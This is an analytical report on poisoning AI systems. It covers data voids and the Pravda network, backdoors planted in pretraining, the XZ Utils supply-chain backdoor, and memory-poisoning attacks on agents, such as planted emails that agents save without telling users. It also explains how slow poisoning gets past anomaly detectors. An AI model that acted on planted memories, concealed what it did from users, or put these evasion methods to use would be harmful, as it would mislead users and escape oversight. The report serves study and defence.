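A page that no search engine has indexed is like a borrower without a credit file. In tests by Guerra and colleagues, submitting new sites to Google took only a form and up to two days, and the sites then appeared in 29% of answers. An older site appeared in 56%. This is some evidence that ageing works on the web, though not for every chatbot, since the new sites appeared slightly more often in ChatGPT's answers. The old site also had links from elsewhere and automatic indexing, so the researchers can't separate the effect of its age from those advantages. An attacker who doesn't want to wait six years can buy an old domain, just as a fraudster can rent a place on a stranger's old credit card.

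The style of the page mattered less. The researchers compared pages that had statistics, citations, technical terms, a summary and safety advice, all features associated with retrieval or citation in a separate test, with pages that had none of these. They found no significant difference, and could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds. This may be because these features help a page beat its competitors, and a page in a data void has hardly any. Claims attached to recent news events did best, and loaded questions about conspiracies did worst, perhaps because such questions made the models more cautious.

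Only 27% of the answers that used or cited the planted material included a warning, such as saying that no other source confirmed the claim. About 22% of all answers repeated an invented claim without one. Sceptical questions drew more warnings but did not significantly reduce how often the planted page appeared.

The study tested questions from people who had already heard the invented term. It doesn't show that MoneyLedger would come up if someone asked for a good budgeting company, and an agent looking for a supplier would be more likely to ask that kind of open question. The versions tested, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, also have successors now. On the other hand, only one page supported each claim. An attacker could publish several pages on different sites that cite each other, and nobody has measured how much more effective that would be.

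### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites, which led some researchers to suspect that the material is really meant for software. By one estimate, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. It tested them on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three questions for each claim, one neutral, one that assumed the claim was true, and one from a user who openly wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 answers. NewsGuard attributed this to "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web with text meant for language models.

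Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a note that the source was disputed or unverified. These references tended to appear on topics where reliable sources had published little. The researchers attributed them to these gaps, known as data voids, and found little support for the grooming theory.

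The headline figures, 33% and 5%, make the two studies look further apart than they are. NewsGuard's 33% counts every answer that repeated a claim, wherever the chatbot had found it. Only 56 of the 450 answers, or about 12%, linked to the Pravda network, which is close to the other study's 8%. NewsGuard also chose claims it knew the network had pushed, and a third of its questions came from a user who wanted false content. Both choices are reasonable for a stress test, but they would raise the rate, so it doesn't show what an ordinary user is likely to see.

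In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reported a test of four chatbots with 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share was about a quarter for malicious questions and about a tenth for neutral ones. Question wording probably also explains part of the disagreement between the two earlier studies. The institute's test covered Russian state media as well as sites like Pravda's, so its rate isn't directly comparable with those studies' rates.

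Deliberate seeding and data voids can also both contribute. Guerra and colleagues deliberately seeded data voids and succeeded with one page per topic. A network that publishes millions of articles on a very wide range of subjects will fill some voids even if nobody planned it. The 2025 studies don't establish whether volume helps on topics that good sources already cover. If it doesn't, an invented company is a much better candidate for seeding than a false claim about a famous one, because nobody else is writing about the invented company.

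### How few documents it takes to poison training

It is harder to tell whether Pravda's articles have also changed what models learn in training. Outsiders rarely know what a company trained on, and they can't remove the suspect pages and retrain a commercial model to see what changes. Researchers therefore train their own models on data they have poisoned.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest such experiment on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) questioned the assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text.

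They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each one began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred randomly chosen fragments of words. The poison was meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone uses the trigger. In this case, the model would write normally unless the phrase appeared, and then produce gibberish.

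One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, and anyone can write that many web pages. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training.

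This experiment tested a trigger phrase, though, not whether a model comes to treat an invented entity as real. A model can learn to produce gibberish from a crude association with one fixed string, but to treat bixonimania as real it would have to connect the name with symptoms and a cause, and bring them up in response to questions worded in many different ways. Like a trigger phrase, an invented name has the advantage that nothing else in the training data contradicts it. It is unknown whether 250 pages would be enough to make a model treat an invented supplier as real. The researchers also didn't check whether their backdoors would survive the safety training companies do before releasing a model. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

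Other experiments test more directly whether a model comes to believe false information. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with false claims about vaccines, using about 2,000 AI-written articles that cost $5 to generate. The share of harmful answers rose by 4.8%. The false claims needed no trigger to take effect, but vaccines are a real subject with a large literature.

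*Layer of Truth* (2025) proposes measuring belief directly by checking whether a model prefers the true or the false ending of a sentence as its further training includes a growing share of false statements. In the examples given, that share starts at 10%, far more than someone could realistically achieve by posting web pages. The method also requires a true version of each statement, which doesn't exist for an invented condition like bixonimania.

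In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on documents about invented facts, with disclaimers saying the contents were false. The models could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but after training they still treated the invented facts as true. The disclaimers weakened this effect only when the facts were outrageous. If a model can learn from text openly labelled as false, Osmanovic Thunström's jokes may not have offered much protection either. However, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the model during training to pretend that the facts were true. Fine-tuning on a concentrated set of documents also influences a model much more than a few pages among billions.

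### An invented programmer

An invented person can also earn trust by doing useful work. The best-documented example in software is "Jia Tan", who spent more than two years helping with XZ Utils, free data-compression tools found in most versions of the Linux operating system. In 2024, the programmer Russ Cox assembled a timeline from the project's public emails and code changes. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

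Jia Tan's first contribution to XZ Utils, in October 2021, was a small settings file for text editors. Useful fixes followed, but Lasse Collin, who maintained the project, was slow to deal with such contributions. In April 2022, someone calling himself Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list about the delays, and in May a "Dennis Ens" joined in. Kumar wrote in June that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, that this was an unpaid hobby project, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of the month, he was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

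Kumar and Ens then disappeared, and neither seems to appear anywhere else online. Their complaints look like a Sybil attack, in which one party runs several false identities that appear independent. The evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has proved that the same people ran all three accounts. Either way, Collin saw what looked like several dissatisfied users and one volunteer willing to help.

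Jia Tan first published a release of XZ Utils, a compression tool, in March 2023. In February 2024, whoever controlled the Jia Tan account added a backdoor hidden in supposed test files. The files attracted no suspicion because compression tools need to be tested on damaged and unreadable files. The script that extracted the hidden code was in the packaged release but not in the public code, where other programmers might have seen it. On some Linux systems, the backdoor altered the remote login program so that anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the machine. In March 2024, someone using the name Hans Jansen asked Debian, a major version of Linux, to adopt the new release.

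Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by accident. He was running speed tests on a development version of Debian when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer. Without this slowdown, the backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer. He traced the problem to XZ Utils and announced it on a public security mailing list on March 29, 2024, five weeks after the first compromised release, when the backdoor had mostly reached test and development versions of Linux.

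Most of Jia Tan's contributions were real improvements, and a reviewer checking them one at a time would have seen a competent and unusually patient volunteer. Jia Tan needed that patience to gain the right to publish releases, which maintainers don't give to strangers. Ageing was essential to this attack, unlike in the data-void experiment, where a new page could succeed within weeks.

### Reputations built by AI

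Jia Tan took about 17 months to get from a first patch to a first release. An AI agent can do the useful work much faster. In February 2026, the security company Socket reported on "Kai Gritun", an account created on February 1 on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Within about two weeks, the account had proposed 103 changes to 95 projects, and 22 projects had accepted some of its code. The profile didn't disclose that an AI agent was running the account, but the agent did so in an email offering its services to one maintainer.

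Socket, which sells software security tools, described this as reputation farming and warned that an attacker could prepare for something like the XZ backdoor the same way. It did not report any malicious code from Kai Gritun, and the motive may only have been to find paying customers. The case shows that an agent can collect a respectable list of accepted contributions in days, though it doesn't show that anyone would have put the agent in charge of a release.

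A programmer's reputation depends partly on how many of their contributions have been accepted, and unlike a repayment record, that number can grow as fast as maintainers approve the work. But an account's age can't be rushed, and GitHub shows when a user joined. A maintainer who checked the date would have seen that Kai Gritun's account was two weeks old. An agent choosing between software packages would also have to check the date and give it some weight.

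## How false records enter an AI agent's memory and affect what it does

A false web page can mislead an AI agent while the agent is reading it. If the agent saves false information from the page, that information can mislead it again weeks later, after the page has disappeared and the user has forgotten about it.

### From a catalogue to an order

Suppose a factory's purchasing manager uses an agent that keeps notes. On March 3, she asks it to summarise a trade catalogue that arrived by email. One entry describes Pellworth Valves, a company that does not exist, as delivering within a week. The agent's developer has told it to keep useful information about suppliers, so it writes the summary and also saves a note that Pellworth sells industrial valves and delivers within a week.

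On April 14, a valve breaks and the manager asks who could replace it quickly. This is a new session, so the model no longer has the catalogue. The agent's software searches the saved notes, finds the one about Pellworth and adds it to the model's input. The agent recommends Pellworth. Nothing in the note shows that the information came from an unchecked catalogue, so it looks much like something the manager herself told the agent.

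The false detail had to get through three stages: writing, retrieval and action. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures these stages separately because an attack can fail at any of them. The agent might have shortened the catalogue entry to the company's name and dropped the delivery time. The search might have missed the note if the manager had asked about a leaking pump. The agent might also have found the note and then looked for other evidence of Pellworth before recommending it. The chance that the whole attack works is the product of three chances:

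P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If the three stages of an attack have success rates of 80%, 50% and 50%, the whole attack works 20% of the time. Studies often report the stages separately, so an attack can have a very high success rate at the first stage but pose only a modest overall risk.

Some early attacks on agent memory needed more access than the catalogue's author has. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) groups attacks by the access they require. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker could write directly to the collection of documents or memories that the agent searched. In MINJA (2025), the attacker needed to be able to question the agent. More recent attacks need only a web page or document the agent will come across in its normal work.

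Payment details are an obvious target for false records. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives an example in which an agent retrieves several memories, including a harmless one that looks suspicious. The false payment address is in a memory that looks normal, and only neutralising that memory changes what the agent does.

### Four ways into memory

The Pellworth note got into memory because the agent judged it useful. Dash and colleagues count this as one of four channels. In this one, the developer uses the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) to have the agent keep relevant information, and the model decides what qualifies. In the most direct channel, the agent comes across an instruction to remember something and saves exactly what is specified. The third is compaction, in which the model summarizes a session when the text gets too long or the session ends. In the fourth, some agents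 turn a task they have just completed into a reusable procedure.

Dash and colleagues trace the danger in these channels to nine weaknesses. Two are in language models, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or track where a piece of text came from. Another two are in the prompts. Rules about what to save tend to be vague, and compaction prompts rarely include instructions to treat outside content differently from the user's own words.

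The other five are in the surrounding software. Typically, nothing checks an entry before the agent saves it, and text from the user, the web and old memories shares one context. Outsiders can influence when compaction happens, because it depends on how much text the agent has read. Nothing inspects a new procedure either, and an agent that refines its own procedures can build on a bad step.

This last weakness resembles ageing in credit fraud, where a fraudster builds up an invented borrower's good record by making the repayments. The agent treats each run that finishes without an error as evidence that the procedure works, so a planted step becomes more established every time the agent uses it, with no further effort from the attacker.

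Dash and colleagues sort attacks into six classes. Two use commands, one that takes effect immediately and one that waits until the user gives a routine reply, such as agreeing to a suggestion. A third repeats a claim in several places before compaction, because the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. The repetition can look like corroboration even if one person wrote every version.

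The remaining three classes contain nothing that looks like an attack. One is a false fact, such as Pellworth's delivery time. Another is an invented record of a past success, which the agent may copy when it meets a similar task. *MemoryGraft* (2025) tested this by placing false success stories in ordinary documentation. Once the agent had saved them, they kept affecting its work until someone cleaned or rebuilt the memory. The sixth class is a harmful step that ends up in a procedure the agent writes for itself.

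### The same model in two agents

To measure these attacks, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases. They ran it on two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, a separate language model checked whether the planted content had reached the agent's memory. The researchers then started a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the content affected the response. In this table, "used" means the share of saved entries that did so:

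| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used | Hermes: saved | Hermes: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate command | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Conditional command | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plain false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Planted procedure | n/a | n/a | 58% | 62% |

OpenClaw has no channel for the last attack. Multiplying the two rates for a plain false fact gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes. Both agents ran the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves saved memory only when the agent decides to search for it.

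A user might well prefer Hermes for these reasons, since it is less likely to forget what the user has told it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the design choices that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison.

The percentages may not carry over to other models. In the email, web and Slack tasks, the researchers also pasted the planted content next to the user's request and labelled it as untrusted. In real use, the agent would fetch the content itself and might see no warning.

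### The sleeper memory study

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six more capable models. They call their attack "sleeper memory poisoning" because the false memory has no effect until it comes up in a later conversation. Each of their 700 test cases paired a false memory with a document, such as a news article, a legal filing or computer code. In 500 cases, the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should behave in conversation. The other 200 concerned actions, such as where the agent should upload the user's files. The researchers had refined the attack text using an automated search.

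When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories in the larger group and Kimi-K2.6 saved 95%, among the highest rates in the study. For memories about actions, the rates were 91.5% and 81%. In another setup, a separate program processed the conversation and then selected what to save, and GPT-5.5's rates dropped to 75% for the larger group and 46.5% for actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model. When it managed its own memory, it saved 64.2% of the larger group and only 6.5% of the memories about actions.

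The software mattered here too. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. The near-perfect score therefore depends on the combination of model, memory system and attack.

The study's other headline figure is that 60–89% of retrieved poisoned memories led to the attacker's intended actions in tasks related to the memory. The abstract and detailed results show that this is what the figure measures, and a later paper, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), interprets it the same way. The study's introduction, however, gives the same range as the rate at which agents retrieved the memories. The retrieval rate for those tasks was higher, at 94–98%.

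The success rate varies much more when all three stages are combined. For memories about actions, the attack worked in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model. The lowest figure is probably Claude Sonnet 4.6's, since it saved so few of these memories. For memories about preferences, beliefs and conversational behaviour, the range was 41% to 74%. On unrelated tasks, the overall rate never exceeded 5%, so a false note about a valve maker is unlikely to matter when the manager asks for help with a holiday booking.

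Pulipaka and colleagues also took some attacks that had worked in the main experiment and tried them by hand on public chatbot websites. The planted memory appeared in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. The problem therefore isn't confined to a laboratory copy of the software, but because the attacks were preselected, these rates don't measure how often a typical attack would succeed.

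### A single email

Anyone who knows a user's address can send them an email, and many personal agents read incoming mail automatically. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this channel for an attack they call MemGhost. The attacker sends one email and never learns how the agent reacted. The attack counts as a success only if the agent saves the false memory, gives the user no sign of it, and behaves differently in a later session.

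The researchers trained a language model to write these emails, using an imitation agent for practice, and then tested it on 56 new cases. When agents checked the inbox on a schedule, with no user present, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on the Claude Code SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, with Sonnet 4.6. When a user asked the agent to check the mail, the rates were 75.0% on OpenClaw and 48.2% on the Claude Code SDK.

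These results make OpenClaw look far more vulnerable than it did in MPBench. The two studies used different models, but the quality of the attack probably also matters. Zhang and colleagues also tried five kinds of handwritten attack, and none ever succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6.

The choice of test cases raised the success rate. Zhang and colleagues inserted 200 candidate memories directly into OpenClaw's memory, one at a time, and kept only the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour. This selection makes sense for a study of how to deliver a false memory, but it removes many cases that would have failed at the last stage. With the same results on the 108 and failure on the other 92, the attack's success rate on OpenClaw would have been about 47%.

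It was easier to stop the attack from staying hidden. In one test, the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. The attack's complete success rate on OpenClaw fell to 1.8%, mostly because the agent's replies now revealed the attack. The agent still saved the false memory in 68% of cases, so someone would have had to notice the disclosure and delete the entry.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an email attack called GhostWriter. In their example, which resembles an ordinary business scam, an email gives a false new address for a colleague. The agent saves it, and the user's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and it influenced later behaviour about 60% of the time. Agents with long-term memory tend to save every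 interaction, which helps explain the first figure.

*Bad Memory* (2026) found agents more resistant to attack. In tests of two agent systems and four models, outside content rarely caused an agent to overwrite its own trusted files, which hold things like project background and rules of behaviour. Content already in those files did influence the agent, including in later sessions. These results are compatible with the MemGhost results if trained attacks can succeed where simpler ones fail. It may also be easier to get a note about a colleague's address into an ordinary memory store than to change a file of standing rules.

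### One false memory over many sessions

Most of these experiments tested a false memory once, soon after the agent saved it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed the effects for longer. They built 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions each, covering tasks such as banking, travel booking and office work. In each run, they added one malicious instruction to something the agent read, usually in the first session, and then let the work continue normally. They compared five memory systems, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

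In sequences of similar tasks, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tuned the attack to each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

A saved instruction wasn't always retrieved later. Before tuning, the memory system Graphiti saved some version of it in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only 33% of later sessions. Graphiti's search returns short facts about how things are related, and these can omit the planted text. A-MEM, which searches notes about whole sessions, retrieved it in 90%.

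The planted content also spread. An agent that acted on the instruction might save a record of doing so, which could influence it later. With tuned attacks on A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions in which the content resurfaced involved entries the agent had written or rewritten after the original attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make an instruction look like established practice. The later entries appear to corroborate the first, but they all come from the same piece of text.

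In the longer sequences, which mixed different kinds of task, agents using four of the five systems acted on the instruction less often as more sessions passed. The exception was Letta, which keeps part of its memory permanently in view. More than 30 sessions later, its agents still acted on the instruction in about 15% of sessions.

Yang and colleagues also filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack. This weakened the attack in every system, partly because the agent's memory searches had more entries to retrieve besides the planted one. With Letta, the attack never affected a later session. With Memora, another of the five systems, it worked at least once in 45% of runs but in only about 5% of later sessions.

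These false memories mostly became less effective with age, while a credit file generally becomes more valuable. However, the researchers planted each instruction only once, whereas a fraudster keeps adding repayments to an invented borrower's file. An attacker could similarly keep adding mentions of Pellworth Valves, but Yang and colleagues leave repeated poisoning to future work.

### Companies seeking trusted status

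The best evidence of attempts to influence agents' memory outside the laboratory comes from marketing by real companies. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that were meant to influence what AI assistants remember.

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request also included an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source, or to favour it in future conversations. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Free software for making these buttons is available online, and its promoters describe it as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

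Microsoft counted only attempts and did not report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the request. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occur. The count covers only links in the email traffic that Microsoft reviewed, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is overall.

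The companies in these cases were real but wanted a better reputation than they had earned. That makes them more like a borrower who pays to be added to a stranger's credit card than like Corey Cato. Still, the cases show that ordinary businesses see a benefit in writing to an assistant's memory and will try it if the tools are free.

Trust in a real company can also help a fraudster. Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust the comments and forum posts on it, which anyone can write. Similarly, credit bureaus accepted whatever the New Jersey ring's sham companies reported about invented borrowers.

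### Single writes and gradual build-up

In nearly all of this research, the attacker plants the falsehood all at once, even if it takes effect much later. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), for example, the agent saves a malicious rule in the first of four sessions, goes through two ordinary sessions, and has the chance to act on the rule in the fourth. The user's first request also tells the agent to save any compliance rules it finds, which makes planting the rule easier than in most real situations.

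*MemPoison* comes closest to testing piecemeal planting. In one group of cases, the attacker splits a falsehood across several plausible-looking records. For Pellworth, one record might mention the company, another its fast delivery and a third its bank details. Without any defence, split falsehoods changed the agent's later behaviour in 51.7% of cases, compared with 45.4% for a single false record. When the agent checked each new record for consistency before saving it, the rate for single records fell by nearly nine-tenths, to 4.8%, but the rate for split falsehoods fell by only a little over half, to 22.5%.

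Splitting a falsehood can make the attack fail, because the agent may need to retrieve several pieces together. Under defences that screen new records, 39% of the split attacks got their pieces into memory, but the agent did not retrieve them all at the right moment. The pieces arrived over a few interactions, with no long period of normal behaviour beforehand.

In the *AgentLAB* benchmark, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) spread their attacks across different kinds of content. In one example, an agent picks up small false claims about the user's habits from an email, a piece of code and a shopping page. Together, these claims make it seem normal to publish files without checking them for private information. In another, a shopping agent that should look for low prices reads a series of product descriptions that gradually steer it towards a brand. Overall, the researchers found that agents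 were highly susceptible to the benchmark's five types of attack. The attacks unfold over a series of interactions rather than over months.

Memory can also drift without an attacker. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday 24-turn conversations and scored the changes they caused in an agent's saved files, with higher scores for riskier changes, such as a new habit of acting without asking for confirmation. With GPT-5.4, ordinary conversations scored 5.47 on average, and adding one planted instruction raised the score to at most 5.96.

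The versions with an attack contained the same chat plus one extra message, so the small gap shows that the extra message added little to the changes the chat was already causing. It doesn't show that a harmless chat is nearly as dangerous as an attack. Xu and colleagues reset the agent's memory after each conversation and scored what it had saved, not what it did afterwards. The result makes gradual build-up more plausible, but each test covered only a single conversation.

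The studies differ as follows in how the content got into memory and when the researchers looked for an effect:

| Study | How the content got into memory | When the researchers looked for an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | One task session | A follow-up session |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | One document | A new conversation |
| Zhang and colleagues | One email | A new session |
| Torres and colleagues | One message | A later request |
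| *Injection-Execution Dissociation* | One session | Three sessions later |
| Yang and colleagues | One item the agent read | Every later session, in sequences of up to 60 |
| *Bad Memory* | One attack, or two in succession | The same session and later ones |
| *MemPoison* | One record, or several over separate interactions | A later task |
| Jiang and colleagues | Several emails, web pages or pieces of code | A later task |
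| Xu and colleagues | A 24-turn chat, either on its own or with one planted instruction | Straight after the chat |

Torres and colleagues describe another attack, Zombie Agents, which needed an agent to store the same content hundreds of times. The attack relied on repetition rather than ageing, and they point out that software that removes duplicates would defeat it.

Experiments with invented entities are even harder to find. The studies of agent memory mostly plant preferences, instructions or false details about real things. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) used an invented jungle animal called the "Wag", but the experiment did not involve agent memory. It planted the made-up facts through users' feedback on a model's answers, which can affect what the model learns in training.

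No published experiment seems to combine the two features most typical of synthetic identity fraud. Such an experiment would introduce an invented supplier to an agent, add ordinary and mostly harmless records about it over many sessions, and then test whether the agent trusted that supplier more than one it had just met. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which describes a memory system, lists a related threat, in which an agent that shares a memory with others behaves normally for a long time and then begins to add false entries. The paper calls this the hardest kind of poisoning to detect, but presents it as a possible threat, not an experimental result.

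## Why slow change escapes detectors, and when an attacker needs patience

Synthetic identity fraudsters may spend years on one false record, while most attacks on agent memory plant all their false information at once. Going slowly helps an attacker if the target trusts older records more, as lenders do, or if a detector looks for sudden changes. Many detectors are poor at catching gradual change.

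### A baseline that learns

Suppose a factory's accounts software monitors the weekly invoices from one supplier. They average $10,000, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary) of $1,000. The software flags any invoice more than three standard deviations, or $3,000, above its baseline, a running estimate of a normal invoice.

The baseline has to learn, because prices and order sizes also change for honest reasons. A common method moves it part of the way towards each new invoice:

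new baseline = old baseline + a × (invoice − old baseline)

The update rate, a, is between 0 and 1. At a = 0.05, the baseline moves 5% of the way each week.

Now suppose the supplier starts padding its invoices, and the padding grows by s dollars every week. This widens the gap between invoice and baseline by s each week, while the update closes a share a of the gap. Ignoring random variation, the gap after t weeks is (s/a) × (1 − (1 − a)^t). It approaches s/a, the level at which the two effects balance (a × gap = s), but never exceeds it.

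At a = 0.05, the gap stays below $3,000 as long as s is below $150. A supplier can therefore raise its invoices by just under $150 a week indefinitely without setting off the alarm. After 100 weeks, the invoices will have risen by nearly 15 standard deviations, to almost $25,000. An invoice that size in the first week would have set off the alarm.

Real invoices vary, so a gap close to $3,000 would set off the alarm about half the time. A careful supplier would add less, say $50 a week, so that the gap settles at $1,000. If the variation follows a normal distribution, about 2% of invoices would then set off the alarm, compared with about 0.1% without padding. Over 100 weeks, the weekly invoice would rise by $5,000 and set off around two alarms, which a busy accounts department might well put down to chance.

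### How many false records it takes

Detectors that use many features of a record together have the same weakness. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed a detector that treats each record as a point in space. It finds the centre of the points it has learned from by averaging them, accepts any new point within a fixed radius of that centre, and flags the rest. The attacker wants it to accept a point that is currently outside the radius.

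The attacker's best move is to submit a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts it, and the centre moves slightly. The attacker then keeps submitting points, each at the new edge.

How far each false point moves the centre depends on whether the detector keeps old data. If it starts with n points and keeps everything, the first false point moves the centre by about 1/n of a radius. Later ones move it less and less, because the detector averages each with more data. Moving the centre by D radii therefore takes about n(e^D − 1) false points, where e is roughly 2.718. If the detector keeps only n points and drops an old one for each new one, every false point moves the centre by the same 1/n of a radius, so the attacker needs only about nD points.

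With n = 1,000 and D = 2, that means about 6,400 points if the detector keeps everything and 2,000 if it uses a fixed window. With D = 5, it means about 147,000 and 5,000. Keeping everything is much safer, but it makes the detector ever slower to adjust to honest changes, and people usually choose a learning detector because it can adjust to them.

Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the old point most similar to the new arrival, hoping to preserve variety, but the attacker's progress was still linear. They tested this version on real web requests, with a detector trained on 250 of them. To get a real attack accepted, the attacker had to make a number of replacements equal to at most 35% of the original 250 points.

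These calculations assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If genuine points keep arriving around the original centre, they pull the detector's centre back towards it. When the attacker supplies a share ν of the new data, and the detector accepts all the genuine points, the centre moves on average by no more than ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the data can move it only about a twentieth of a radius, and moving it two radii requires two-thirds of the data.

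Once the centre has moved far enough, some genuine points fall outside the accepted region. The detector rejects them, which raises the attacker's share of the data it learns from. Kloft and Laskov close this loophole by having the detector return to a safe earlier state and stop learning whenever its false positive rate exceeds a limit. If the attacker supplies 5% of the data and the limit is 1%, the cap rises only from 0.053 to 0.063 radii.

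This cap gives little protection against invented entities. A well-known company has thousands of genuine records that would pull the average back, but every record about Pellworth Valves, the invented supplier, comes from the attacker. The attacker's share is therefore 100%, and at that share the formula gives no limit. A baseline drawn from all suppliers would be harder to move, but the attacker wouldn't need to move it if Pellworth's records already looked typical.

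### The boiling frog experiments

The best-known experiments on slow poisoning date from the late 2000s and concern internet traffic. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic across a large network and flagged unusual surges. The paper assumed that operators retrained the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it had flagged.

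The attacker planned to flood a victim with traffic (a denial-of-service attack) without the detector flagging it. The attacker first added junk traffic along the same route so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal. On data from Abilene, an American research network, the unpoisoned detector missed 3.67% of attacks. After one week of junk traffic that raised the route's average traffic by 10%, it missed 28%.

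In the slow version, the attacker increased traffic a little more each week. The researchers called this "boiling frog" poisoning, after the folk tale about a frog that stays in slowly heating water. At 5% growth a week, the detector missed 50% of attacks after three weeks, a result the group had already reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). At 15% growth a week, it missed more than 70%.

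The attacker had to raise traffic by about 18% to reach 50% in a single week. Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so the slow attacker reached a similar level with little change from one week to the next. At growth rates of 5% or less, the detector rejected only about 5% of the junk. At 15% growth it rejected much more at first, but after about a month, training on bad data had lowered its rejection rate to about 5% as well.

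The multi-week results come from simulated traffic. Real traffic varied too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently even without an attack, so Rubinstein and colleagues simulated steadier traffic based on one real week. They regarded this as an easy case for the detector, which makes its failure more significant. It is less clear how much a slow attacker would gain on a real network where the detector was already unreliable.

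They also built a more robust detector using statistics related to the median, the middle value in a sorted list. One very large invoice among eleven changes the average a lot but barely changes the median. Poisoning had little effect on this detector, but like the cap on the centroid detector, it relies on most of the data being genuine.

Gradual poisoning has not succeeded in every later test. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) attacked a detector for industrial equipment. The detector uses a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings, and it flags those the network reproduces badly. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector and could gradually feed it false readings, as long as none set off an alarm. This worked for only a few types and sizes of attack. On a widely used dataset from a water treatment test plant, the detector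 withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks, possibly because physical laws link the sensors. An attacker who falsifies a tank's water level, for example, also has to account for the pumps and valves. Records about a company constrain each other much less.

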